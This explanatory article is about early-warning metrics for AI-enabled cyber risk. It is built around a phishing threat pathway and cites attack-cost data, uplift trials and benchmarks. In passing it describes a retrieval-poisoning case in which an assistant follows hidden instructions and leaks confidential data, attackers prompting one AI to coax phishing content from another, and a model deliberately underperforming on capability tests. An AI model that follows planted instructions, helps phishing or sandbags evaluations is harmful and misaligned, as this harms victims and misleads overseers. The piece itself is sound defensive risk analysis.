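# Early-warning metrics for AI risk: measuring the steps of a threat pathway before harm occurs

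## What an early-warning metric is and where the idea comes from

An early-warning metric for AI risk is a repeated measurement of a step between an AI system's abilities and a serious harm, such as a large cyberattack or the loss of human control over the system. The measurement is meant to change early enough for people to put safeguards in place before the harm occurs. A count of the harm itself can't give this warning, because losses appear in the statistics only after they have happened.

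Phishing is a good first example because its steps are easy to see. A phishing email pretends to come from a trusted sender to get the recipient to open a malicious link or give away a password. *Phishing attacks*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) last reviewed in February 2024, describes a real case. Attackers sent 1,800 emails to a financial company with about 4,000 employees. The emails posed as an urgent invoice and carried variants of Dridex, a family of malware that steals banking details. They were well written, though not tailored to individuals. The company's filter stopped 1,750 of them. Staff ignored or reported 36 of the remaining 50 and clicked on 14. In 13 of those cases, the malware failed to install because the devices had up-to-date software. One copy installed itself and tried to contact its operator, but the company detected and blocked the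 connection, seized the device and cleaned it within a few hours. NCSC's *Multi-layered phishing mitigations* (2024), a one-page chart of the same attack, gives the count at each step, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Step | Number that got this far | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Email sent | 1,800 | |
| Email reached an inbox | 50 | 2.8% |
| Employee clicked | 14 | 28% |
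| Malware installed | 1 | 7% |

The company could track every one of these numbers. Suppose (the figures are invented) that another 1,800 emails arrive a month later, the filter again lets 50 through, and staff click on 28 of them. The company may well lose nothing this time either, and its loss statistics would be the same for both months. But the share of delivered emails that staff click on has doubled. A security team tracking that share would learn that the emails have become more convincing, or perhaps that the staff have become busier, though it couldn't tell which from the count alone.

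In the real attack, the first sign that anything had passed the filter came from employees, who reported 25 emails, some after clicking. NCSC calls staff who feel safe to report mistakes a "valuable early warning system". It also warns that people have a reason to keep quiet if their organisation seems to prize the absence of reports. A badly chosen metric can therefore reduce the information it depends on. NCSC suggests counting reports as well as clicks.

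### Terms

A *threat pathway* is the sequence of steps by which an AI system's abilities or behaviour could lead to a specified harm. For example, a model writes a convincing invoice email, the email gets past the filter, an employee clicks, malware installs itself, and the attacker empties an account.

A *node* is a step or condition on the pathway whose state can change and which someone could in principle observe, such as the share of delivered emails that employees click. Some nodes are conditions outside the AI model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) breaks AI-enabled phishing into nodes that include the type of attacker and the speed at which defenders adapt, as well as the model's command of language.

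A *critical node* is one where a change would alter the overall risk most, because it is a bottleneck or lies on many pathways. In the NCSC case, the filter is the obvious candidate. If it failed completely, 36 times as many emails would reach inboxes, whereas if staff clicked on every email that reached them, clicks would rise less than fourfold. Bottleneck analysis is a systematic way to find critical nodes.

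*Leading indicators* change before the harm and *lagging indicators* change after it. The click share is a leading indicator, and the FBI's annual count is a lagging one. Jackson and colleagues report that the count for 2024 was 193,407 complaints of phishing and spoofing, with more than $70 million in reported losses. Lagging counts also tend to be incomplete. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion that victims of all kinds of internet crime reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide damage (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion). The two figures measure different things (the larger one includes spending on defence), so the gap overstates the under-reporting, but Anterola and colleagues are surely right to treat the FBI figure as a lower bound. Whether an indicator leads or lags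 also depends on the event it is compared with. A malware installation, for example, is a lagging indicator of the click but a leading indicator of the theft that follows.

*Uplift* is how much an AI system raises an actor's chance of success, speed or scale compared with a stated *baseline*, such as what the same actor could do without the system. The measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. In an experiment by Heiding and colleagues (2024), which Jackson and colleagues cite, fully automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, against 12% for traditional phishing, an uplift of 42 percentage points. Human experts did about as well as the AI, so the uplift in clicks over them is close to zero, although an automated attack presumably costs far less.

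Many AI developers use a third baseline, comparing a new model with the AI models already available. Jackson and colleagues think this is a mistake because it makes growing danger look like normal progress. For example, if three successive models each raised an attacker's success rate by ten percentage points over the last, the developer would see three modest increases, even though the attacker's success rate would be thirty points higher than without AI. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) had made a similar request a year earlier in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, asking developers to judge whether a rise in risk is minimal or substantial by comparison with an appropriate base case.

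*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies two further terms from corporate risk management to AI. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a signal of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of malicious emails that the company's filter stopped (97%). The one infected device was a *near miss*, an event that went part of the way along a threat pathway without causing the full harm.

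### Where the idea comes from

The oldest source of the idea is safety engineering. Probabilistic risk assessment rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power and other hazardous industries (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, 2025). It uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a burst pipe in a reactor, and branches forward at each point where a safeguard may work or fail. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backward to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Engineers assign a probability to each branch and multiply along a path to get the probability of that path.

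This gave later work on AI a way to reason about accidents that have never happened. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures of an aircraft occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers can't wait that long to check the figure, so they can check it only by estimating how likely each step toward a failure is. Nuclear engineers also used the sequences that end in reactor core damage to decide where extra safeguards would help most, which is roughly the idea of a critical node.

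This method is hard to apply directly to AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, each with a known failure rate. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be divided this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways nobody mapped in advance. In their adaptation, assessors therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, often a factor of ten wide, instead of giving precise probabilities.

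Cybersecurity extended the idea from accidents to planned attacks, in which the attacker needs several steps to succeed in order. The "cyber kill chain", which analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011, divides an intrusion into stages that run from reconnaissance through delivery and installation to the attacker's final objective. Blocking any stage stops the attack, and detecting an early one gives the defender time to prepare for the next. OneSpan's *Phish for Thought* (2020) places the first layer of defence in the NCSC's advice (email filters, protection against spoofing, less public information about staff) at the reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery stages. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, breaks attacks into finer steps. Jackson and colleagues recommend mapping tests of AI models onto it, so that the tests cover a broad range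 of what attackers do and not just one favourite class of exploit.

Anterola and colleagues write the logic of such a chain as a product:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the probability that a stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. For the campaign against the financial company, from sending to installation, the product is 50/1,800 × 14/50 × 1/14, or 1 in 1,800. A change in any factor changes the product, so it can be useful to monitor a stage that has not yet led to any loss.

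The list of indicators comes from intelligence services. During the Cold War, American and allied analysts wrote down what an enemy would probably have to do before attacking, such as calling up reservists or moving fuel and ammunition forward, and checked incoming reports against the list. Cynthia Grabo, who did this work for the US government for decades, described it in her book *Anticipating Surprise*. It helps to write the list in advance, before anyone has a reason to explain away an awkward report. Warning analysts also learned to accept that indicators are ambiguous, since the same troop movement can precede an invasion or an exercise. Researchers have since adopted the approach to look for signs that humans are losing control of an AI system.

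### Capability and risk

AI developers have mostly taken a narrower approach, setting *capability thresholds* in their safety frameworks. These are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework places a model at its "High" level for cyber risk if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", such as by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

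Starting with capabilities makes sense because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it, when nobody outside the company has used or misused it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk, and that risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. The paper recommends that companies first define how much risk is acceptable, then use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds, which seems a reasonable order in practice.

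The trouble comes when the capability stands in for the risk altogether. A capability is a source of risk. Whether harm follows depends, as Koessler and colleagues note themselves, on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. Anterola and colleagues make the dependence explicit. For each pathway they take

expected harm per year = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds and h the average harm of a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all pathways.

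In an invented example, criminals run 1,000 phishing campaigns a year against a group of firms, 1% succeed, and each success costs $50,000, so the expected harm is $500,000 a year. A better model doubles the success rate, and the harm rises to $1 million. The firms then adopt logins that a stolen password can't open, which brings the success rate back to 1% and the harm back to $500,000. The model's test score doesn't change when the firms change their logins. If the firms had kept their old logins and the number of campaigns had doubled, the harm would have reached $2 million, again with no change in the score.

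Risk also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can reach over the internet. Restricted access lowers the factor below 1. Open weights, which are files that anyone can download and alter, can raise it above 1 because users can remove the safety training. They acknowledge that their values are illustrative assumptions. The structure is more convincing than the figures, but it is enough to show that the same capability can carry different levels of risk.

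Google DeepMind's cyber threshold of September 2025 depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do. So, as Anterola and colleagues observe, the same model could reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold.

Jackson and colleagues also object that most thresholds are yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model just below the line as safe and one just above it as dangerous, without showing how fast models are approaching the line. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, as a remedy. Their complaint is a little too broad, because Google DeepMind's framework provides for "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which should flag that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests.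 This is an early-warning metric, similar to the yellow and red lines that others have proposed. But it covers only the capability node, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework half marks for risk monitoring for that reason.

Even the capability node is measured unevenly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in capability, and that much of the most informative data, such as the share of a laboratory's experiments and code that AI agents produce, is internal to the companies.

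The risk along a pathway changes when models improve, attackers change their methods, or outside conditions change. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 produced phishing websites in about 31% of attempts, limited partly by how much text it could process at once. Later models can process more than twenty times as much. They also describe attackers using one AI system to write prompts that get another to produce phishing material, a change in method that requires no new model. Software updates, an outside condition, prevented infection in 13 of the 14 clicks at the financial company. A firm that had delayed its updates could have had 14 infected devices from the same emails.

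## Breaking a threat into steps and finding the ones that matter most

The financial company in the NCSC's case could reconstruct the attack afterwards from its own records. For an early-warning metric, someone has to list the steps of an attack before the harm occurs, and they must first choose which attack to describe.

### Choosing an attacker, a target and a method

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how the nonprofit SaferAI models the risk of cyberattacks. SaferAI defines each scenario by its attacker, target and method. It places attackers on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which runs from OC1 (hobbyist hackers) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). The targets are 16 critical infrastructure sectors drawn from American and British government lists. For methods, SaferAI starts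 from seven kinds of attack, including phishing, that Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) selected in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. Together these make 560 combinations, too many to study closely.

SaferAI cut these down to nine in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, and removed near-duplicates, unrealistic combinations (amateurs generally can't attack critical infrastructure), and scenarios in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine the list.

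| Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Deception by email, such as posing as a supplier |
| OC2 | The same | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | The same | Phishing and password-stealing malware |
| OC3 | The same | Flooding a service with traffic |
| OC3 | Small enterprise | Break-in through a public-facing application, then ransomware |
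| OC3 | Large enterprise | The same |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Moving from office computers to industrial controls, then sabotage |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | The same |
| OC5 | Organisations of interest to foreign states | Malware that changes its form, then data theft |

The rows in each of two pairs differ only in the size of the target. Comparing them is meant to show whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

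The rule about AI's expected contribution is the most doubtful. It saves work, but a warning system built on it would have no metric for an attack if experts had wrongly assumed that AI would not help with it.

### Writing down the sequence

An assessor can write the sequence from either end, and Wisakanto and colleagues recommend doing both. Working forward, the assessor starts from a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, such as a model that writes persuasive invoice emails. The email passes the filter, an employee opens the attachment, malware installs itself, and the attacker reaches the payment system. Working backward, the assessor starts from the money leaving the account and looks for what must have happened just before. This can reveal a route that the forward pass missed. For example, an employee may have believed the invoice and paid it. That route needs no malware, so the software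 updates that protected the financial company would not stop it, and a count of infected devices would give no warning.

Wisakanto and colleagues build their pathways from six elements, which one of their examples illustrates. The source, which can be a capability, a field of knowledge or a kind of access, is an AI assistant's ability to add outside documents to its store of reference material. The hazard next to the source is that an attacker could plant a document with hidden instructions. In the intermediate step, the assistant files the document. Later it retrieves the text while handling an ordinary query and follows the instructions. This is a "propagation operator", their term for a mechanism that carries a risk from one step to the next or enlarges it. The hazard at the far end is that the assistant forwards confidential data to an outsider, and the endpoint is the harm to people's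 privacy.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a simpler scheme. It describes six risks by a hazard, an event and a consequence, and expands each risk into a flowchart. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model with offensive abilities, the event is an attack, and the consequence may be damage to critical infrastructure. Chin assigns no probabilities and maps only one scenario for each risk, but the flowcharts still show that safeguards could act upstream on the model's abilities, downstream through better defences, or later still by limiting the damage.

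SaferAI's method is narrower than either, because an expert must be able to put a number on each step. Murray and colleagues criticise the approach of Wisakanto and colleagues for producing a potentially overwhelming choice of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less detail on each pathway because they would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The approaches can be used together. A single SaferAI scenario can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work, so it makes sense to search widely first with the methods that need less expert time, then use SaferAI's on the few pathways that look worst.

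How finely to divide a pathway is a matter of judgement. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and easier to match with a test of an AI model. But Murray and colleagues warn that any list of specific methods will miss some that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for neighbouring steps, so their combined estimates may describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole. SaferAI therefore splits a step only until an expert can estimate it and every way AI could help is visible. It leaves out steps that only make the attack easier and steps whose failure is already counted in another step.

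The steps come from the 14 "tactics" in MITRE ATT&CK, such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers skip some tactics, repeat others and change the order. To simplify, they give each tactic a single probability of success, however often the attacker uses it. They considered drawing a detailed attack tree for one typical network, but decided that no single network could represent a whole class of targets and that the tree would require too many estimates.

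An attacker can attempt some steps by several methods, and the probability of completing such a step depends on how the methods combine. In a made-up example, one method has a 20% chance of success and another has a 30% chance. If the attacker needs both, the probability is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both independently, it is 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%. If trying one rules out the other, it is 20% or 30%, depending on which the attacker chooses.

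### The phishing example in numbers

Like Anterola and colleagues, SaferAI multiplies attempts, probability of success and damage, but it splits attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes per year. The split is useful because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. The running phishing example keeps a single figure for attempts and counts major losses instead of dollars. It resembles the first row of the table above, and all its numbers are invented.

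Criminals of modest skill make 10,000 phishing attempts a year against a group of mid-sized firms. The firms' filters let 10% through. Of the people who receive these emails, 12% act on them by opening an attachment, giving away a password or paying a false invoice. Of those cases, 1% become a major loss.

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 1.2 major losses a year

| Step | Baseline | Cases a year | Largest possible increase |
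|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 10,000 a year | 10,000 | No fixed limit |
| Email passes the filter | 10% | 1,000 | 10-fold |
| Recipient acts | 12% | 120 | 8.3-fold |
| Major loss follows | 1% | 1.2 | 100-fold |

The 12% is a share of the emails that arrive and not of those that the criminals send.

### What makes a node critical

In a simple product like this one, a given percentage change in any factor changes the result by the same percentage. If the criminals make 50% more attempts, losses rise from 1.2 to 1.8 a year. They also rise to 1.8 if the filters let through 15% instead of 10%, or if 18% of recipients act instead of 12%. The formula therefore gives no reason to watch one step rather than another. (Percentage *points* are a different matter. One extra point at the filter, from 10% to 11%, brings losses to 1.32, while one extra point at the last step doubles them.)

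The steps differ in how much their success rates can still rise. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a success rate of 12% can rise at most 8.3-fold, and one of 90% only 1.1-fold. A step that attackers nearly always pass is therefore a poor place to look for signs that AI is helping them. Similarly, SaferAI doesn't estimate AI's effect on steps that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time. Such a step may still be an excellent place to stop attackers, because a safeguard that cut their success rate from 90% to 9% would remove nine-tenths of the losses.

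By this measure alone, the last step in the example would be the most critical, since it could in theory rise 100-fold, but that figure depends partly on how the chain is divided. The 1% might consist of three steps, in which the attacker gets a foothold in the firm's systems (20%), reaches the payment system (25%) and gets money out (20%). Their product is still 1%, but none of them can rise more than fivefold, which is less than the step at which recipients act could rise. A better measure is how much a step could plausibly rise. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails got 4.5 times as many clicks as traditional phishing. A better-written email does much less to get a fraudulent payment past a bank's checks. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a more general version of this exercise, in which analysts take one ability or condition at a time, imagine it at its highest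 plausible level with everything else held fixed, and see which new harms become possible.

A node also matters more if it lies on several pathways. Suppose the same criminals also buy stolen passwords, which give them another 60 footholds a year, and 1% of these become major losses. This adds 0.6 losses and brings the total to 1.8. If twice as many recipients act on phishing emails, the total rises 67% to 3.0. If instead the last step becomes twice as likely on both routes, the total doubles to 3.6.

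Assessors must count such a shared step only once. If an attacker can get in by either of two independent routes, each with a 50% chance, and then needs a final step with a 10% chance, the probability of success is 0.75 × 0.10, or 7.5%. Working out each route separately and then combining them gives 9.75%, because that counts the final step as two independent tries. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared nodes directly.

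The last consideration is how early a change would become visible. With an average of 1.2 losses a year, chance alone would produce three or more in about one year in eight (assuming that losses occur independently), so a firm that saw three couldn't tell whether anything had changed. About 83 emails a month reach recipients, and about ten of these people act. If that rate doubled, about 20 would act, which would rarely happen by chance in a single month. The filter comes earlier still, but its failures are hard to count because an email that slips through looks legitimate until somebody reports it. In this example, the recipients' actions give the earliest usable signal, but the last step lies on more pathways, so it would be sensible for a firm to watch both.

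### Where attackers spend their effort

Besides using probability, we can find critical nodes by looking at how much work each stage of an attack takes, as Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind do. Some stages have traditionally needed months of skilled work, which limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. AI could greatly reduce the work those stages require.

They chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group and on incident records from Mandiant, Google's security company. They compare this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. By tracking the cost of the same attacks over time, a defender could see whether AI is making them cheaper. For phishing, they identified three steps that hold attackers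 back because they take effort: gathering information about the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it.

To see where the effort in an attack goes, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to assess 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onward, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money a median security expert at Google would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000. They defined a bottleneck as any phase that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

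| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (building the malware or other tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (the theft or sabotage itself) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

The shares add up to about 100%, so they appear to be averages over all 13 attacks. Each share is also the most that AI could save at that phase. If weaponization became free, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. If installation became free, the same budget would pay for only 3% more attacks. In the large data breaches, the effort was spread more evenly, so making any single phase cheap would save less.

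These figures are rough. Only one or two experts estimated the cost of each attack, and a single case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, raises the average cost of the "actions on objectives" step from $16,500 to $525,000. The estimates also use a Google expert as the reference person. Writing malware may take such an expert a few weeks, but an amateur may be unable to do it at all, however much time they have. AI could therefore make an attack possible for the amateur rather than just faster, so the 10% rule is more informative about skilled attackers than about the criminals in the phishing example.

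Rodriguez and colleagues propose four measures of how much easier AI makes a phase of an attack: the time it takes compared with a human or a non-AI tool, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise the user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. They tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on evasion (avoiding detection and attribution), 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Google released that model in December 2024, so the scores are out of date. The more lasting finding is that existing tests concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities, where the model did worst, and neglected evasion, where it did best.

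The share of challenges solved doesn't measure savings in hours or dollars. The paper includes a colour-coded chart of potential savings by attack and phase, but estimating those savings from the scores still takes judgement.

SaferAI prefers probability to cost because probability applies to every kind of risk, whereas cost requires converting time, money and knowledge into one unit. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a purely cost-based model may give a simpler idea of uplift. Dropping cost altogether would be a mistake. For example, if a phishing AI gets no more clicks than a human expert but works for a fraction of the price, that affects the number of attempts (10,000 in the running example) but not the 12%.

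### What a map leaves out

Any map covers only the pathways that somebody thought of. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term, a small probability that the harm occurs by a route outside the model. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, so its estimates cover only the listed routes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favours historically common scenarios. It would probably leave out an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm, for example. They argue that such novel attacks are likely to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is a fair defence of an estimate of next year's losses, but a weaker one for a warning system, because defenders need the most time to prepare for unfamiliar attacks.

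The Google data have a related gap. Part of the record covers the use of Gemini by hacking groups that Google already knew about, so it would not include groups that used another company's model or that nobody had identified.

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way in which AI could cause harm, so they work through a broad catalogue of abilities, knowledge, access and affected parts of society, and add cases from incident databases and specialist lists. A simpler check is to compare the map with actual incidents. If the firms in the phishing example suffered four major losses in a year and two of them involved no phishing email, the map would be missing a route. Near misses are better for this check than losses because they are more frequent and do less harm.

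Attackers can also bypass a step that defenders are watching. If the criminals switched from emails to phone calls, the share of recipients who act on emails would stay at 12%, or might fall, while losses rose. A successful safeguard makes this more likely because it gives attackers a reason to try another method.

The best response is to monitor the points where different routes meet. Whether the criminals get in by email, by phone or with a stolen password, they still have to get the money out, so an unusual payment request is a useful warning sign in every case. These points tend to come late in the chain, which leaves less time to respond, so monitoring them works best alongside an earlier metric for each of the main routes. It also helps that switching routes takes effort, since attackers presumably chose their usual route because it was the easiest, but AI may be making the alternatives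 easier too. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as the effort and expense of attacks change, and they plan to keep updating both their set of attacks and their list of bottlenecks.

Some shared nodes lie outside the attack itself. SaferAI's models depend on tests of what an AI system can do. If the testers fail to bring out the system's full ability, or if the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every pathway will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of such a failure would outweigh every other parameter if a model included it. They leave this analysis to future work, but their expectation is a strong reason to treat the quality of testing as a critical node.

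Slow, cumulative harms are harder to break into a chain of steps. In Chin's pathway for a gradual loss of control, capable AI systems spread through the economy and displace human workers, who lose their income and eventually their autonomy. This pathway has no attacker to stop or single event to prevent. His environmental pathway has no triggering event either, because emissions from data centres do damage continuously. SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

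Wisakanto and colleagues handle some of these cases with a propagation operator they call "accrual", in which small harms add up to a large one. In their example, an AI system makes slightly biased medical diagnoses. The harm grows with use and spreads when other healthcare providers adopt similar models. An early-warning metric for this pathway would follow a running total, such as the number of patients diagnosed or the share of hospitals that rely on similar models, instead of the chance that an attempt succeeds. Chin's historical parallel for environmental harm suggests that measuring and reducing a quantity can work when there is no attack to intercept. In 1974, scientists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators, might destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out.

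A running total is less useful when the parts of a system react to one another. Chin compares the gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to a large sell order and to each other's sales. American stock indices lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded in less than half an hour. The shift to automated trading had taken years, and anyone could have tracked its growing share of the market. That share would have shown that the market was becoming more exposed, but not how close it was to a crash.

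## Turning a step into something that can be measured

Defining a node and listing its possible states before choosing a metric lowers the risk of picking a number that is convenient but may mislead, such as the share of automated trading. The assessor can then choose something observable to represent the node, set a baseline, and decide how often to measure and how much error to accept.

### From node to metric

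One node in the phishing example is "recipient acts on the message". Its definition must specify who the recipient is, what counts as acting, and what has already happened. The running example already specifies the first two, and its 12% baseline covers only emails that have passed the filter. A tester can easily overlook this last condition. If they send 1,000 emails through a filter that lets in only 10%, and divide the number of people who act by 1,000, the result will be about 1.2% instead of 12%, because it combines two nodes, passing the filter and acting on the message.

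Jackson and colleagues explain that each node in a Bayesian network has a finite set of states whose probabilities add up to 100%. For example, the recipient of a phishing email might delete it, report it, click on a link and stop there, or go on to act. A yes-or-no node would be easier to measure but would hide some changes that matter. In the survey behind *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), participants who didn't intend to click were less likely to report a message, rather than just delete it, the more personalised it was. If real employees behave the same way, a firm could get fewer early reports of personalised phishing, even from staff who don't fall for it.

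Assessors can't watch every employee read every email, so they need a substitute they can observe. A common one is a simulated phishing email with a different link for each person, which lets a server record who clicked. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on about 9,000 university employees and logged whether each person opened the email, clicked on the link and entered login details.

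For nodes that depend on an AI model's ability, the stand-in is usually a benchmark, a standard set of tasks. Murray and colleagues look for a benchmark that other researchers accept and on which the best models still score well below the maximum. They also want its tasks to resemble the step and have a clear order of difficulty, so that experts can reason about the hardest task a model can solve.

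The baseline for a step often has to come from historical rates and case studies. SaferAI asks an expert to review these estimates, and it once tested whether a reviewer was paying attention by sending him twelve probabilities, three of them falsified along with their reasoning. He objected to all three. One reviewer isn't much evidence, but the check is easy to run and worth copying.

A firm that runs its own phishing tests can set a baseline by including the same set of older emails in every round, sent each time to staff who haven't seen them. Suppose the click rate rises from 12% to 18% on the older emails and from 24% to 36% on AI-written ones. Both rates have risen by half, so staff have probably become busier or less careful, and there is no sign that the AI-written emails have become more convincing. If the firm had tracked only the AI-written emails, it couldn't have told these explanations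 apart.

How often to measure a step depends on how fast it can change and how long a response takes. If a firm needs six months to introduce safer logins, an annual test could reveal a change too late. The size of the test depends on how much error is acceptable. If the true rate is 12%, a test on 100 people will usually give a result between 6% and 18%, and a test on 1,000 people will usually give one between 10% and 14%. The smaller test is large enough to detect a jump to 54%, but not a rise to 15%.

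### How close the evidence is to the step

Some kinds of evidence resemble the real step much more closely than others. The table starts with the most distant.

| Kind of evidence | Example for phishing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test | A model answers questions about persuasive emails | Whether it can write one |
| Practical task | It writes an email and judges rate it | Whether a busy employee would believe it |
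| Simulated environment | An AI agent researches an invented employee, then writes and sends the email | Real people and real defences |
| Trial with people | Staff or volunteers receive the email without warning | How criminals choose targets, and what follows a click |
| Field data | Firms count clicks on real attacks | Often, whether AI wrote the email |

The evidence closest to real attacks can be less useful for early warning. Field data arrive only once attackers are using the system. Trials with people are expensive, and Murray and colleagues point out that the results apply to one generation of models and soon go out of date. SaferAI therefore relies mainly on benchmarks, which are cheap enough to run on every new model. Jackson and colleagues think question-and-answer tests can help track models during development, although a model that passes one may still lack the skills of a competent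 attacker.

A sensible compromise is to run cheap tests on every model and hold occasional trials to check that the scores still relate to what people can achieve.

### Whether recipients act on the message

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured clicks directly. They recruited 101 people through university flyers and mailing lists, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups of about 25. The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email providers accepted it, and 12% clicked. An email written by human experts drew clicks from 54% of its group. An automated system that used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to research each person online and write a personalized email also reached 54%. When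 a human could correct the system's work, 56% clicked.

With groups this small, the true rate behind the 54% could plausibly be between 35% and 72%, and the one behind the 12% between 4% and 30%. These ranges don't overlap, so the emails almost certainly differed in effect. However, the automated emails drew on each person's own work, whereas the control email only mentioned a research seminar, so the comparison can't separate the quality of the AI's writing from the effect of personalisation. The human experts matched the AI with a single email about research jobs that suited everyone in their group, though Heiding and colleagues doubt that one email would work as well on a more varied audience.

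Only 60 of the 101 participants were active, meaning they claimed their gift card within a week or clicked on the link. Heiding and colleagues suggest that some of the others never checked their email, so the true click rates may be higher. That is plausible, but dividing the clicks by the number of active people would make the rate too high, because everyone who clicked was counted as active.

In the running example (whose other numbers are invented), replacing the baseline of 12% with 54% gives:

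10,000 × 0.10 × 0.54 × 0.01 = 5.4 major losses a year

The baseline was 1.2. Using the plausible range of 35% to 72% instead gives between 3.5 and 7.2 losses.

This calculation treats every click as an act and leaves the last step at 1%. But a click may not lead to a loss, because the employee may become suspicious of the page that opens, a software update may stop the malware, or the bank may refuse the payment. The 1% might also change as the emails change. Careful people might click on a very convincing email but stop when asked for a password, so a smaller share of clicks would lead to losses. The email could also persuade more people to go through with the whole thing, which would raise that share. We can't tell which happens from a trial that records only clicks.

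Bethany and colleagues cite a study of real phishing campaigns in which at least 7.42% of visitors to the fraudulent pages gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction. Not every such transaction would be a major loss, but a firm needs a ratio like this to estimate financial losses from clicks.

The 2024 trial also found that researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system did both for about four cents. The time and cost per email affect how many attempts an attacker can make.

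The 54% figure is now dated, and later results are hard to compare with it. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people clicked, a rate of 11% per person but 4.5% per email. The running example counts emails, so the comparable figure is 4.5%, which would give 0.45 losses a year, fewer than the baseline.

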